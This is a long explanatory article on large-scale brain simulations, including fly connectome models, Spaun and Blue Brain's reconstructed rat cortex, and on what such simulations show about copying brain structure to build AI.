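# Large-scale brain simulations and what they show about brain-inspired AI

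## What a brain simulation copies, and the idea it is used to test

A brain simulation is a computer model of many neurons and their connections that runs forward in time. Researchers build such models mainly to study brains, or in the hope of trying out treatments on the simulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists another motive, which is to find a path to AI systems with an architecture like our own. The idea is that engineers could reach advanced AI by copying parts of the brain's structure before anyone fully understands how that structure works.

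Researchers now have a fair amount of evidence to test the idea on. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated pieces of rodent cortex cell by cell. The European Union's Human Brain Project spent ten years pursuing a similar goal on a larger scale. A Canadian group designed the Spaun model to perform simple mental tasks, and several groups have simulated the mapped wiring of worms and fruit flies. These models copy very different things, and none copies everything in a brain.

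The basic part of a brain is the neuron, a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons arrive on its branches, the dendrites, and raise or lower the voltage. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the neuron's synapses, which are its junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical transmitter that either excites the receiving neuron, bringing it closer to its own threshold, or inhibits it. A fruit fly's brain has roughly 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the 2024 paper that mapped one. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

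### How much of a neuron to copy

A biophysically detailed model includes each neuron's branching shape and its ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. The usual equations go back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 work on the squid's giant axon. They describe separate sodium, potassium and leak currents, with gates that open and close as the voltage changes. To represent the neuron's shape, the modeller divides it into compartments, gives each its own channels, and lets the voltage in one affect its neighbours. A branch can then produce its own local spike, which a neuron modelled as a single point cannot do. These models need a lot of computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations take from a few hundred to well over a thousand arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, and a neuron may have thousands of compartments,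 though two to five seem to be enough for many purposes.

The integrate-and-fire neuron throws away the shape and the channels. It costs some 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, which is why most simulations of whole insect brains use it. One equation governs the voltage between spikes:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the neuron's voltage and $du/dt$ is how fast it is changing. The leak term, $-(u - u_{\text{rest}})$, pulls the voltage back toward its resting value, more strongly the further away it is. $I(t)$ is the current arriving from other neurons at time $t$, and the membrane's resistance $R$ determines how much that current changes the voltage. The time constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the voltage responds, and so how long the effect of an input lasts. Under a separate rule, when $u$ reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and sets $u$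 back to a reset value.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a reset to rest. A steady input worth 10 millivolts raises the voltage by 10 and holds it there, so the neuron never fires. An input worth 20 millivolts would raise it by 20, but the voltage reaches the threshold after about 28 milliseconds and resets, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. Because firing starts so abruptly, a modest error in a threshold or a synapse can switch a pathway on or off.

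To make a network, the modeller lets each spike of neuron $j$ deliver a pulse of current to neuron $i$, with a size given by a weight $w_{ij}$. The simplest recipe for the weights comes from a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it, every neuron received identical parameters, and every weight came straight from the wiring diagram:

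$$w_{ij} = c \, s_j \, A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ is excitatory and $-1$ if it is inhibitory, and $c$ is one constant for the whole brain, which the group found by trial and error.

A network of rate units also drops individual spikes, so it loses their timing. Each unit holds one number, its average firing rate, and computes the next value from a weighted sum of the other units' rates. These units closely resemble the ones in artificial neural networks. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) models the wiring of a fly larva this way, with no fitted parameters.

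Nobody knows which of these levels is the right one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, lists eleven, from the software modules of classic AI down to quantum interactions inside molecules. Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that a faithful copy of a human brain would need something between spiking networks and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. According to the roadmap, a coarser model needs less computing power but more understanding of the brain, because its builders have to know which details they can safely leave out. A simplified copy of a brain therefore contains a theory of what matters in brains, whether or not its builders intended one.

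### What a connectome records and leaves out

Most of the recent models copy a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and have software trace each neuron from slice to slice while people correct its mistakes. The result is essentially the table of $A_{ij}$. Researchers often also use the images to predict which transmitter each neuron releases, which gives $s_j$. Everything else in the two formulas above (the threshold, the time constant, the resistance, the constant $c$) has to come from other experiments, fitting, or guesses.

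The synapse count does not measure the strength of a connection. Mineault points out that it leaves open how much current a synapse passes and with what delay. The map also doesn't show how readily a neuron fires, since electron microscopy reveals very little about ion channels and receptors. The predicted transmitter can also be wrong. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking network of 172,433 neurons built from one female fly. In a living fly, one pair of cells quiets the odour-memory circuit, but in the network the pair excited it, because the image-based prediction had assigned the cells the wrong transmitter.

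Electrical synapses, where current flows directly from cell to cell without a transmitter, are missing too. The fly's escape jump depends on one between a large neuron called the giant fibre and the motor neuron for the jumping muscle. In the connectome that Minnick and colleagues used, this link consists of 13 chemical synapses, half a percent of the motor neuron's input, and the simulated signal stopped there. The signal got through once they added a connection by hand to represent the electrical synapse.

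Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that alter how whole circuits respond. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models still largely leave them out, and researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds that exist. A connectome also records one animal's wiring only as it was at death. It may contain traces of what the animal learned, but it does not contain the learning rules, which determine how experience changes synapses.

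*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) makes the pessimistic case that the unmeasured quantities can make very different circuits behave alike and very similar circuits behave differently, so the wiring alone does not determine what a network will do. The optimistic case is that wiring still rules out many possibilities. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, compares the brain to a microprocessor, which no one could hope to reverse-engineer without a circuit diagram. In some circuits, the wiring diagram comes close to explaining the function. Mineault's example is the fly's internal compass, a physical ring of neurons whose connections shift a patch of activity around the ring as the fly turns.

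Flies may be a favourable case, though. Their brains vary little from one animal to the next, and Mineault contrasts them with the mammalian cortex, where much more of the function comes from learning. If that is right, a wiring diagram could explain far less of brain function in a mouse than in a fly, and success with insects would not necessarily carry over to human-like intelligence.

### Three routes to advanced AI

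Writers on the future of AI commonly distinguish three ways to build it. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, for instance, compares AI built from the ground up, AI based loosely on the principles of the human brain, and whole brain emulation.

A whole brain emulation is a simulation faithful enough to behave as the particular brain it copies would. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate how demanding this standard is with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that there was none.

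Designing from scratch is the opposite extreme and takes little or nothing from biology. The hybrid path lies in between: its builders copy some neural structure without fully understanding how it works. Most writers call the product neuromorphic AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, described this path in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation. He wrote that a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off, but that researchers might learn enough of its basic principles for programmers to adapt them without getting every biological detail right. He disliked this route because it could succeed without full understanding. He also expected work on emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, his book *Superintelligence*,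 published the same year, also argues that the two technologies are coupled, so that people who try to build an emulation may end up with neuromorphic AI, and that this is "probably bad".

The idea goes back to a section of the roadmap headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is from knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. They argued that emulation mostly needs the second kind of knowledge, which means a database of all the necessary low-level facts and the local rules that determine how the brain changes from one moment to the next. If the parts are right, the behaviour follows, and the builders may never learn how. But they added that emulation would still take some functional understanding, if only to recognise which data are relevant, and that it would work only if there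 is some scale below which fine detail stops affecting the larger dynamics. They wrote very little about the hybrid path beyond remarking that engineering based on partial results would be useful for pattern recognition, AI and links between brains and computers.

The argument for emulation doesn't support the hybrid path, although people often apply its reasoning that builders needn't understand what they copy. In the roadmap, the builders don't need to know what a part is for because they copy all the parts that matter. A partial copy lacks that protection, because someone who copies half of a circuit without knowing what it does has no particular reason to think it was the right half.

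Bostrom's version of the hybrid path avoids this difficulty because his programmers borrow principles from the brain. His examples of principles already known were that the brain is a neural network, that it learns by reinforcement (from reward and punishment), and that it handles perception in a hierarchy. But these principles are so broad that a great deal of ordinary AI has counted as neuromorphic for decades. The more interesting proposition, which brain simulations can test, concerns structure, meaning specific wiring or cells copied from a real nervous system.

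### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong form of the proposition is that copied structure produces cognition by itself. A circuit copied from a brain and connected to a body or a task would perceive, remember or decide without training. The weak form is that copied structure helps a network learn, so that one starting with a brain's wiring learns faster, from less data, or to a higher standard than it otherwise would. Someone could accept the weak form and reject the strong one.

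The best evidence for the strong claim would be an untrained model that performs a task with every parameter fixed in advance, while a rewired control fails. The control is the same network with its connections shuffled, usually so that each neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. In a test of this kind by Minnick and colleagues, an untrained fly network in a simulated body reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, and the rewired control reached 18%. This supports the view that wiring can produce behaviour, at least behaviour as simple as walking to a smell. However, the network acted through an interface, the rules that turn the world into sensory activity and neural activity into movement, and this interface converted motor-neuron firing into ready-made forward steps. Success is weaker evidence for a brain model when the interface solves more of the task.

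Failure is harder to interpret, because when a copied circuit does nothing useful, a defender of the strong claim can always reply that the copy lacked some ingredient. The giant fibre shows that this reply is sometimes correct, but accepting it every time would make the claim impossible to refute. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a remedy from the writer Nick Szabo, who wanted the designers of any untested technology to name their unproven assumptions and the experiments that would check them. For a brain simulation, that means choosing the level of detail and the measure of success before the run. A model that then meets its specification but performs no task is evidence against the strong claim at that level of detail, and so is a model that works only after its builders have adjusted it to perform the task.

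The weak claim allows training, but training can make almost any large network do something. A trained network with a fly's connections therefore doesn't support the claim just by playing a game or steering a body. Mineault looked at the source code of several popular demonstrations from 2026 and concluded that the connectome was "beside the point" where programmers had trained it, or had trained a flexible controller on top of it. To support the weak claim, modellers have to give the real wiring, the rewired control and an ordinary network of similar size the same training, and the real wiring has to perform best. Even then, the result may depend on how the modellers chose the unmeasured quantities. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* describes a model of the fly's odour-learning circuit in which the real wiring performs better than shuffled versions under two tuning methods and worse under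 a third.

A win also doesn't show which feature of the wiring produced it. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* reports that almost any network with the same numbers of connections and the same weights reproduced the overall gain and the dimensionality of the response, which are roughly how strongly the network reacts and in how many independent ways. Only the exact wiring reproduced the routes that signals took. If a head start in learning depended on properties like gain and dimensionality, an engineer could work from a few statistics of the wiring and would not need the map. The design would still draw on biology, but much less than is assumed in the hybrid path.

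## How to tell cognition from realistic brain activity

Cognition is the use of information to perceive, remember, learn, reason or decide. A simulation can have lifelike rhythms and firing rates without doing any of this, and a simulated animal can look lifelike on video without doing it either. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands of their simulated fly as it walked to odour sources. They then turned its starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the commands, ignoring the network's output. The fly reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when it started from the same turned position and the network responded to sensory input. Someone watching only the legs would have had trouble telling the two apart.

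### A chip with brain-like activity

The best-known warning about lifelike activity comes from a study of a computer chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, producing the equivalent of a complete connectome. A simulation based on this map could run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Because engineers understand the chip at every level, Jonas and Kording could check their findings against how it works.

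The researchers removed one transistor at a time from the chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. No transistor specialises in a game, though. Transistors carry out small generic operations, such as adding two bits, and the games depend on them differently. In a brain, the same result might have been mistaken for the discovery of an area specialised for Donkey Kong.

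Recordings from the chip were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a visual neuron fires more for certain images, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had a direct role in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over a patch of the chip had rhythms that differed by region, with a mix of frequencies similar to that in brain recordings. Neuroscientists often look to such rhythms for clues about computation, but in the chip they were a by-product. A statistical method for inferring which region influences which correctly identified some links and missed others.

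Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods might not lead to an understanding of the brain, however much data researchers collected. They acknowledged that a brain isn't a processor, that their simulation only started the games and never played them, and that a task that isolated one operation might have made the lesions more informative. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already criticized lesion studies through a parable in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers hit with a hammer, learns that the display needs a video card, and still doesn't know how a computer works.

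Much of the later discussion has been about what would count as understanding. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that engineers understand a chip as a hierarchy of modules, and that nobody knows whether the brain is organised this way. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) calls for a formal definition that requires the researcher to summarise a circuit's computation faithfully and concisely. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes trying the tools on artificial networks, but concedes that nobody fully knows how those work either, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has succeeded. None of this affects the narrower result that a device with one kind of part and no biology produced activity much like a brain's.

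The chip simulation also shows that copying can work. It ran the games because it had the right wiring and the right rule for each transistor, and it didn't depend on anyone knowing what any part was for. People on the hybrid path hope for roughly the same thing. But the other team had copied the whole processor, and engineers know exactly how its one type of transistor behaves, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

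### Six tests

The answers to six questions are better evidence of cognition than realistic brain activity is. A model can do well on one question and badly on another, so it matters which ones its builders have asked.

1. Does the activity match recordings from the animal? In the fly network of Minnick and colleagues, any odour set off about 68% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode smells in the mushroom body (the part of the insect brain that links odours with reward and punishment). In living flies, 5 to 10% respond. The same network still found nearly all the odour sources, so a model can do badly here and perform well.

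2. Does the model perform a task? A score needs something to compare it with. The simulated fly reached about 30 of 32 sources. A random walk at the same speed reached about 2, and a controller that knew where every source was, but stopped whenever it walked into a wall, reached 29.

3. Does it handle new cases? Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, reports that Spaun, a model with 2.5 million neurons, recognised 94% of handwritten digits from outside its training data, against about 98% for people. In a harder task, Spaun sees that 0 0 7 4 becomes 7 4 and that 0 0 2 4 becomes 2 4, and has to work out what 0 0 1 4 becomes. A stored list of the examples would be no help.

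4. Does it learn, and from the right experience? Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakened certain mushroom-body synapses whenever a punishment signal was on. All 20 simulated flies had approached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. However, punishment without the odour had nearly the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were firing anyway. The flies learned from the pairing only after the group had cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength.

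5. Do lesions cause the deficits seen in the animal? Removing the mushroom body stopped the simulated fly from approaching odours but left its walking intact. Removing the same number of neurons at random did much less harm to its approach. To pass, the model would have to show the same pattern as a living fly after the same operation. A selective deficit isn't enough, since the chip had those too.

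6. Does performance fall when the wiring is shuffled but the interface is kept? The fly's score fell from 95% to 18%, which is a clear pass. The details make it less impressive. The interface itself worked out which way to turn from the difference in smell between left and right. From the mushroom body it took a single number, called the valence, for how attractive the odour was. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring reached 0.1 on average. When the group set the valence by hand to about its normal value, the same flies reached 2.55.

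Only the shuffle directly tests whether the copied wiring is responsible for the model's performance. A model could do well on the other five because its designers found another way to get the same results.

### A rewired control with four neurons

Suppose a simple animal has one odour sensor and one motor neuron on each side. Each sensor excites the motor neuron on the opposite side through 10 synapses. A smell on the left makes the right legs push harder, so the animal turns left, toward the smell. To make the control, the modeller swaps the receiving ends of the two connections.

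| | Real wiring | Rewired control |
|---|---|---|
| Left sensor excites | right motor neuron | left motor neuron |
| Right sensor excites | left motor neuron | right motor neuron |
| Outputs from each sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs to each motor neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Response to a smell on the left | turns left, toward it | turns right, away from it |

Every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before, and both connections have the same strength, but the animal now walks away from its food. So its steering depends on which neuron connects to which, and no one could have predicted it from the number of connections alone.

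In a larger network, the usual method repeats this swap many times on pairs of connections. *Null Models of Economic Networks* (2011) credits it to Maslov and Sneppen, and notes that it keeps each node's number of inputs and outputs but not necessarily their total strength. If the two connections above had 12 and 8 synapses, for example, the left motor neuron would go from 8 input synapses to 12. Simple versions can also produce some shuffles more often than others, a bias that *Unbiased degree-preserving randomisation of directed binary networks* (2011) aims to correct. Minnick and colleagues instead shuffled the receiving ends of all 11.75 million connections at once, with a new shuffle for each simulated fly.

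The interface has to stay the same because a flexible one can undo the shuffle. In the four-neuron animal, the interface is the rule that the left motor neuron moves the left legs. If a programmer trained a new interface for the rewired network, it would learn to send the left motor neuron's signal to the right legs, and the animal would find its food again. Both networks would then get the same score, so the score could not be used to distinguish the original wiring from the shuffled wiring.

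Many simulated animals have a trained interface of this kind. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley says researchers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. The article is about *The digital sphinx*, a preprint in which researchers trained a network with a worm's wiring to make a simulated fly's body walk. A public reviewer of the preprint asks for the same control, and adds that imitating a stretch of recorded behaviour may be a computationally simple task anyway.

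### Enough detail, or the right behaviour

One school of thought holds that function will emerge from enough accurate detail, so researchers should measure and copy first and look for behaviour afterwards. Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation uses the same reasoning, and the simulated chip supports it. For brains, though, the reviewer of *The digital sphinx* writes that it is generally unclear what modellers should measure and how finely, and cites Blue Brain as a lesson. Without a target behaviour, modellers also have no good way to tell whether a detail missing from their model matters.

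Chris Eliasmith, who led the work on Spaun, takes the opposite view. In *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* (2014), he complained that the big models from the Human Brain Project and IBM showed no interesting motor, perceptual or cognitive behaviour, which made them hard to compare with much of what is known about the brain. He wants builders to tie a model to behaviour from the start and to vary the level of detail to suit the question. But a designer who starts from a task may build in the solution. The model's success then shows that neurons could do the task that way, but not whether the brain does.

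Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that an explanatory model should contain only the detail that makes a causal difference. This seems right, but modelers can apply it only once they know which details make a difference. To find out, they need a model that does something, so they can test whether removing a detail changes what it does.

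Defenders of the large projects can reply that critics misunderstand what the projects were meant to build. According to Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), who all took part in the Human Brain Project, its goal was less to model particular brain areas than to create general-purpose simulators on which scientists could run many candidate models. It would be unfair to fault such software for lacking behaviour of its own. But on this defence, the software itself is not evidence for emergence either, because any such evidence would have to come from the models that people run on it.

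### Two proposed Turing tests

A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) proposed an embodied Turing test, which a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues suggest working up through worms, flies, fish and rodents to primates.

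This would be a demanding test of ability, but it would be far too easy as a test of copied brain structure, because a conventional controller trained on recordings of beavers could pass without copying any part of a beaver's brain. Zador and colleagues want engineers to extract principles from animal brains, and they designed the test to measure whether the resulting machines can do what animals do.

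Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, object that very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Their test therefore covers internal activity as well. Researchers show the same stimuli to several animals and to the model, and compute two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

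Here $X_i$ is the recorded activity of animal $i$, $X_m$ is the activity of the model, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the researchers' chosen measure of difference. The first set contains the distances between animals, and the second contains the distances between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. The model is thus allowed to differ from a brain about as much as one brain differs from another. In the full test, the model's behaviour must meet the same standard.

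A model could pass for the wrong reasons here too. In the extreme case, a played-back recording of another animal would pass on any stimulus in the recording while computing nothing, because its distances from the remaining animals are by definition distances between animals. Testing with new stimuli would reveal this, and Feather and colleagues call for repeated rounds with new data.

Small samples are a more practical worry. With three animals, each set has only three distances, so a standard rank-based test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however bad the model is. The model could then fail only on the second condition. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or limited recordings can make the test too lenient, but they blame the datasets.

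Ordinary image-recognition networks already come close on some benchmarks. For one area of monkey visual cortex, they predict neural responses at about 90% of the level that Feather and colleagues set by comparing animals with each other. Models of frontal cortex, hearing and language do much worse. The visual result weakens the argument that brain-like activity is a reason to copy wiring, because these networks developed such activity by training on pictures, without a connectome. Neither Turing test includes a rewired control, so passing either would not show whether the copied structure was responsible.

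### Whether steering and simple learning count

Consciousness, meaning whether a system has any experience at all, is separate from cognition. None of the six tests measures it, so a model that passed them all might or might not be conscious. Zador and colleagues remark that the success of language models shows how readily people attribute intelligence, agency and even consciousness to whatever they are talking to. A film of a simulated fly rubbing its legs together could easily have the same effect.

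The dispute is about where cognition starts. On the stricter view, a cognitive system has to hold information that is no longer in front of it, combine it, and apply it to new situations. Reflexes and steering don't qualify, and there is good evidence that very simple mechanisms can produce them. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* describes the robot "tortoises" that Gray Walter built in the 1940s. A simple analog circuit made them move in a natural-looking way as they steered toward light, backed away from obstacles, and returned to a charging hutch when their batteries ran low. Valentino Braitenberg later imagined vehicles with each light sensor wired to the opposite motor, much like the four-neuron animal above.

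Zador and colleagues take the looser view. They argue that basic sensorimotor circuits, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, already have some form of adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from little evidence, and that abstract thought is a recent addition that depends on these circuits. On this view, even a fly's feeding involves a rudimentary decision. In the network of Minnick and colleagues, sugar excites the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, but a simultaneous bitter taste almost silences it. Zador and colleagues also expect that once machines match the perception and movement of animals, human-level intelligence will be a much smaller step. That is harder to accept now that language models have become good at mathematics and programming without an animal's motor skills. But Zador and colleagues could be wrong about the route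 to AI and still be right that cognition has no sharp lower boundary.

Associative learning is the borderline case, because the animal's response depends on which things occurred together in its past. In the adjusted version of the fly network, learning about one odour also carried over to others. An odour that shared three of the trained odour's five input channels showed 70 to 96% of the effect, and one that shared none showed 13 to 28%. It seems reasonable to call this a minimal form of cognition, but we would also expect it if similar smells activate many of the same neurons, with no reasoning involved. Someone who holds the stricter view could fairly ask for a case that such overlap doesn't explain, such as Spaun's completion of a new number pattern.

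## Cortex rebuilt cell by cell: Blue Brain and the largest simulations

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, on an IBM supercomputer. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, later helped persuade the European Commission to fund the Human Brain Project. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, a 2024 review, traces Blue Brain to his conviction that researchers could model a whole brain without first understanding it fully. The hybrid path starts from much the same premise, although Blue Brain's official aim was to understand the brain and its diseases, not to build useful AI.

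The first target was a column of neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Markram and his students had been collecting data on rat cortex since the 1990s. According to Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, the collection included results from about 20,000 experiments in many laboratories. Ten years after the launch, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described the first major result, a digital version of a piece of rat cortex about the size of a grain of sand.

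### Building the tissue

The piece came from the part of a two-week-old rat's cortex that handles touch on the hind limb. It measured 0.29 cubic millimetres and held about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped its wiring or measured the strength of most kinds of connection, so the method is largely a way of filling in the missing data.

The team first recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living tissue and stained them. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. Slicing had cut off many branches, so software regrew the missing ends. It also made extra neurons by copying the traced ones with small random changes to the angles and lengths of their branches. The resulting library covered 55 shape types. The team also injected pulses of current into about 3,900 neurons and sorted the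 responses into 11 electrical types, such as neurons that fire steadily and neurons that stutter. Neurons of the same shape type can belong to different electrical types, and the team found 207 combinations of shape and electrical type.

Markram and colleagues next worked out how many cells there should be and where to put them. Published densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which was too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. They counted again and found about 109,000. Software then scattered the cell bodies through the six layers of the cortex in the measured proportions and gave each one a shape whose branches would end in suitable layers.

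The team inferred the wiring from this geometry. There were about 638 million contacts, places where one neuron's axon came close enough to another neuron to form a synapse. If all of them had been synapses, a typical neuron would have connected to nearly all of its neighbours. Real cortical neurons connect to far fewer, usually through several synapses each. So the software deleted some contacts at random, then removed connections that had too few contacts, and then removed more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. About one contact in 17 survived. The resulting wiring diagram is plausible, but it isn't a connectome, because none of its connections corresponds to a particular connection in a particular rat. The team generated 42 versions, using measurements from five animals and their average.

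To make the neurons fire, the team gave them up to 13 kinds of ion channel, modelled with Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations. Nobody knew the density of each kind in each part of every neuron, so an optimisation algorithm varied the densities until a simulated neuron responded to current pulses much as the recorded neurons had, with spikes of similar height, width and frequency. The team copied these densities into other neurons of the same type, tested the copies with pulses that the algorithm hadn't used, and kept the ones that behaved enough like real cells, about 40%.

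The team also had to set the strengths of the synapses. The types of neuron formed 27,625 kinds of connection, far too many to measure, so the team sorted synapses into six classes and wrote rules to extend the available measurements to the rest. At first the simulated synapses had too little effect. The team strengthened them until the responses of the well-measured connections matched experiments, and concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the strength of excitatory synapses about threefold and inhibitory ones about twofold. They then checked ten kinds of connection not used in this adjustment. The simulated and measured responses correlated at 0.6, which is decent but leaves plenty of room for error in any one connection.

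### What the simulated tissue did

When Markram and colleagues ran the model with a steady current that held the neurons near their thresholds, bursts of activity spread through the layers about once a second. Slices of real cortex produce similar bursts. For a closer comparison, they joined seven copies of the circuit into a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons and changed the calcium level in the simulated fluid around it.

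Calcium affects how likely a synapse is to release its transmitter, and the effect differs between excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Laboratory brain slices usually sit in fluid with 2 millimolar calcium, about twice the level in a living brain. When the team lowered the calcium in the model, the slow bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices, recorded from them with an array of 60 electrodes, and saw the same change.

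This prediction could have failed, but it is less clear that it needed 31,000 detailed neurons per column. As Markram and colleagues acknowledge, theorists already knew from much simpler networks that the balance between excitation and inhibition determines which state a network is in. Someone who knew how calcium shifts that balance might have guessed the result. The detailed model added an estimate of the calcium concentration at which the change would happen, between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar depending on which animal's measurements went into the circuit.

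In a separate check, the team calculated that the volume should contain 184 million synapses in total, including those from neurons elsewhere in the brain, and electron microscopy of comparable tissue gave 182 million. But the calculation relied on a published figure for the number of synapses per micrometre of dendrite, so the agreement mostly supports the lengths of the simulated branches and doesn't show that the right neurons connect to each other.

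The most striking results were replications of experiments on living animals. The team did not adjust the model's parameters for these tests, a policy they called "zero tweak". To imitate the flick of a whisker, they sent a single pulse down 60 fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Most of the neurons that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, inhibitory cells first, as in recordings from anaesthetised rats, but fewer of the model's neurons reduced their firing. Like a real brain, the model had both "choristers", which fire in time with the population, and "soloists", which don't, though it had somewhat more choristers. It also reproduced precisely timed triplets of spikes, and inhibition that cancels most of the excitation reaching a neuron.

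"Zero tweak" fairly describes the parameters inside the model, which the team had fitted to other data. But the team did choose the conditions for running it. All the replications took place near the transition between synchronous and irregular firing, and Markram and colleagues report that the effects they examined appear only there. The spike triplets, for example, disappeared when calcium was set to 1.0 millimolar. That level is in the middle of the range they cite for the living brain, 0.9 to 1.1, but the replications generally used about 1.25, a level reported as animals fall asleep. The match with living animals therefore depended on this choice, although it has a reasonable justification and adjusting one setting gives far less freedom than adjusting millions of synapses.

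One experiment came closer to testing what the tissue could be used for. The team stimulated bundles of ten thalamic fibres at two places and checked whether single neurons in layer 5 responded differently to the two. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. A brain might use such differences to tell where something touched the skin. But the simulation had no other neurons set up to use them, and the researchers detected them with a statistical test on the spike times. In that respect, the neurons resembled the transistors that tracked pixel brightness in the simulated chip.

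It is unsurprising that the tissue did no more than this. About 80% of the synapses on its neurons would normally come from outside the piece, and the model supplied only the thalamic ones, roughly 1% of the total. It also left out electrical synapses, neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and plasticity, the process by which experience changes synapses. A living piece of cortex that was cut off from the rest of the brain and unable to learn would presumably not perform a task either.

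Eliasmith, of the Spaun project, was unimpressed for a different reason. He told Scientific American, in *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, that the model was far more complex than the simple things it captured. Markram replied that it was a first draft and would improve as new experiments added detail.

### Larger regions and a test of the wiring

Later models were mostly larger versions of the same idea. The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* describes a 2019 wiring model of the whole mouse neocortex, with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synaptic connections. This was a set of rules for generating plausible wiring, meant as a basis for future simulations. A working model of part of the mouse thalamus followed in 2023, with 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses. It reproduced several findings about activity in wakefulness and sleep.

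The project also extended its model of rat cortex from one small column to most of the area that handles touch. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, describe a model with 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about 135 times as many neurons as the 2015 column, placed in an atlas that follows the curves of the cortex. The model rests on limited data. All but 58 of the 1,017 traced neurons came from slices, where the axons are unreliable beyond about a millimetre, so a separate algorithm added the longer connections using data on which regions project to which. The team substituted measurements from mice, adult animals or other parts of the cortex where data on young rats were missing.

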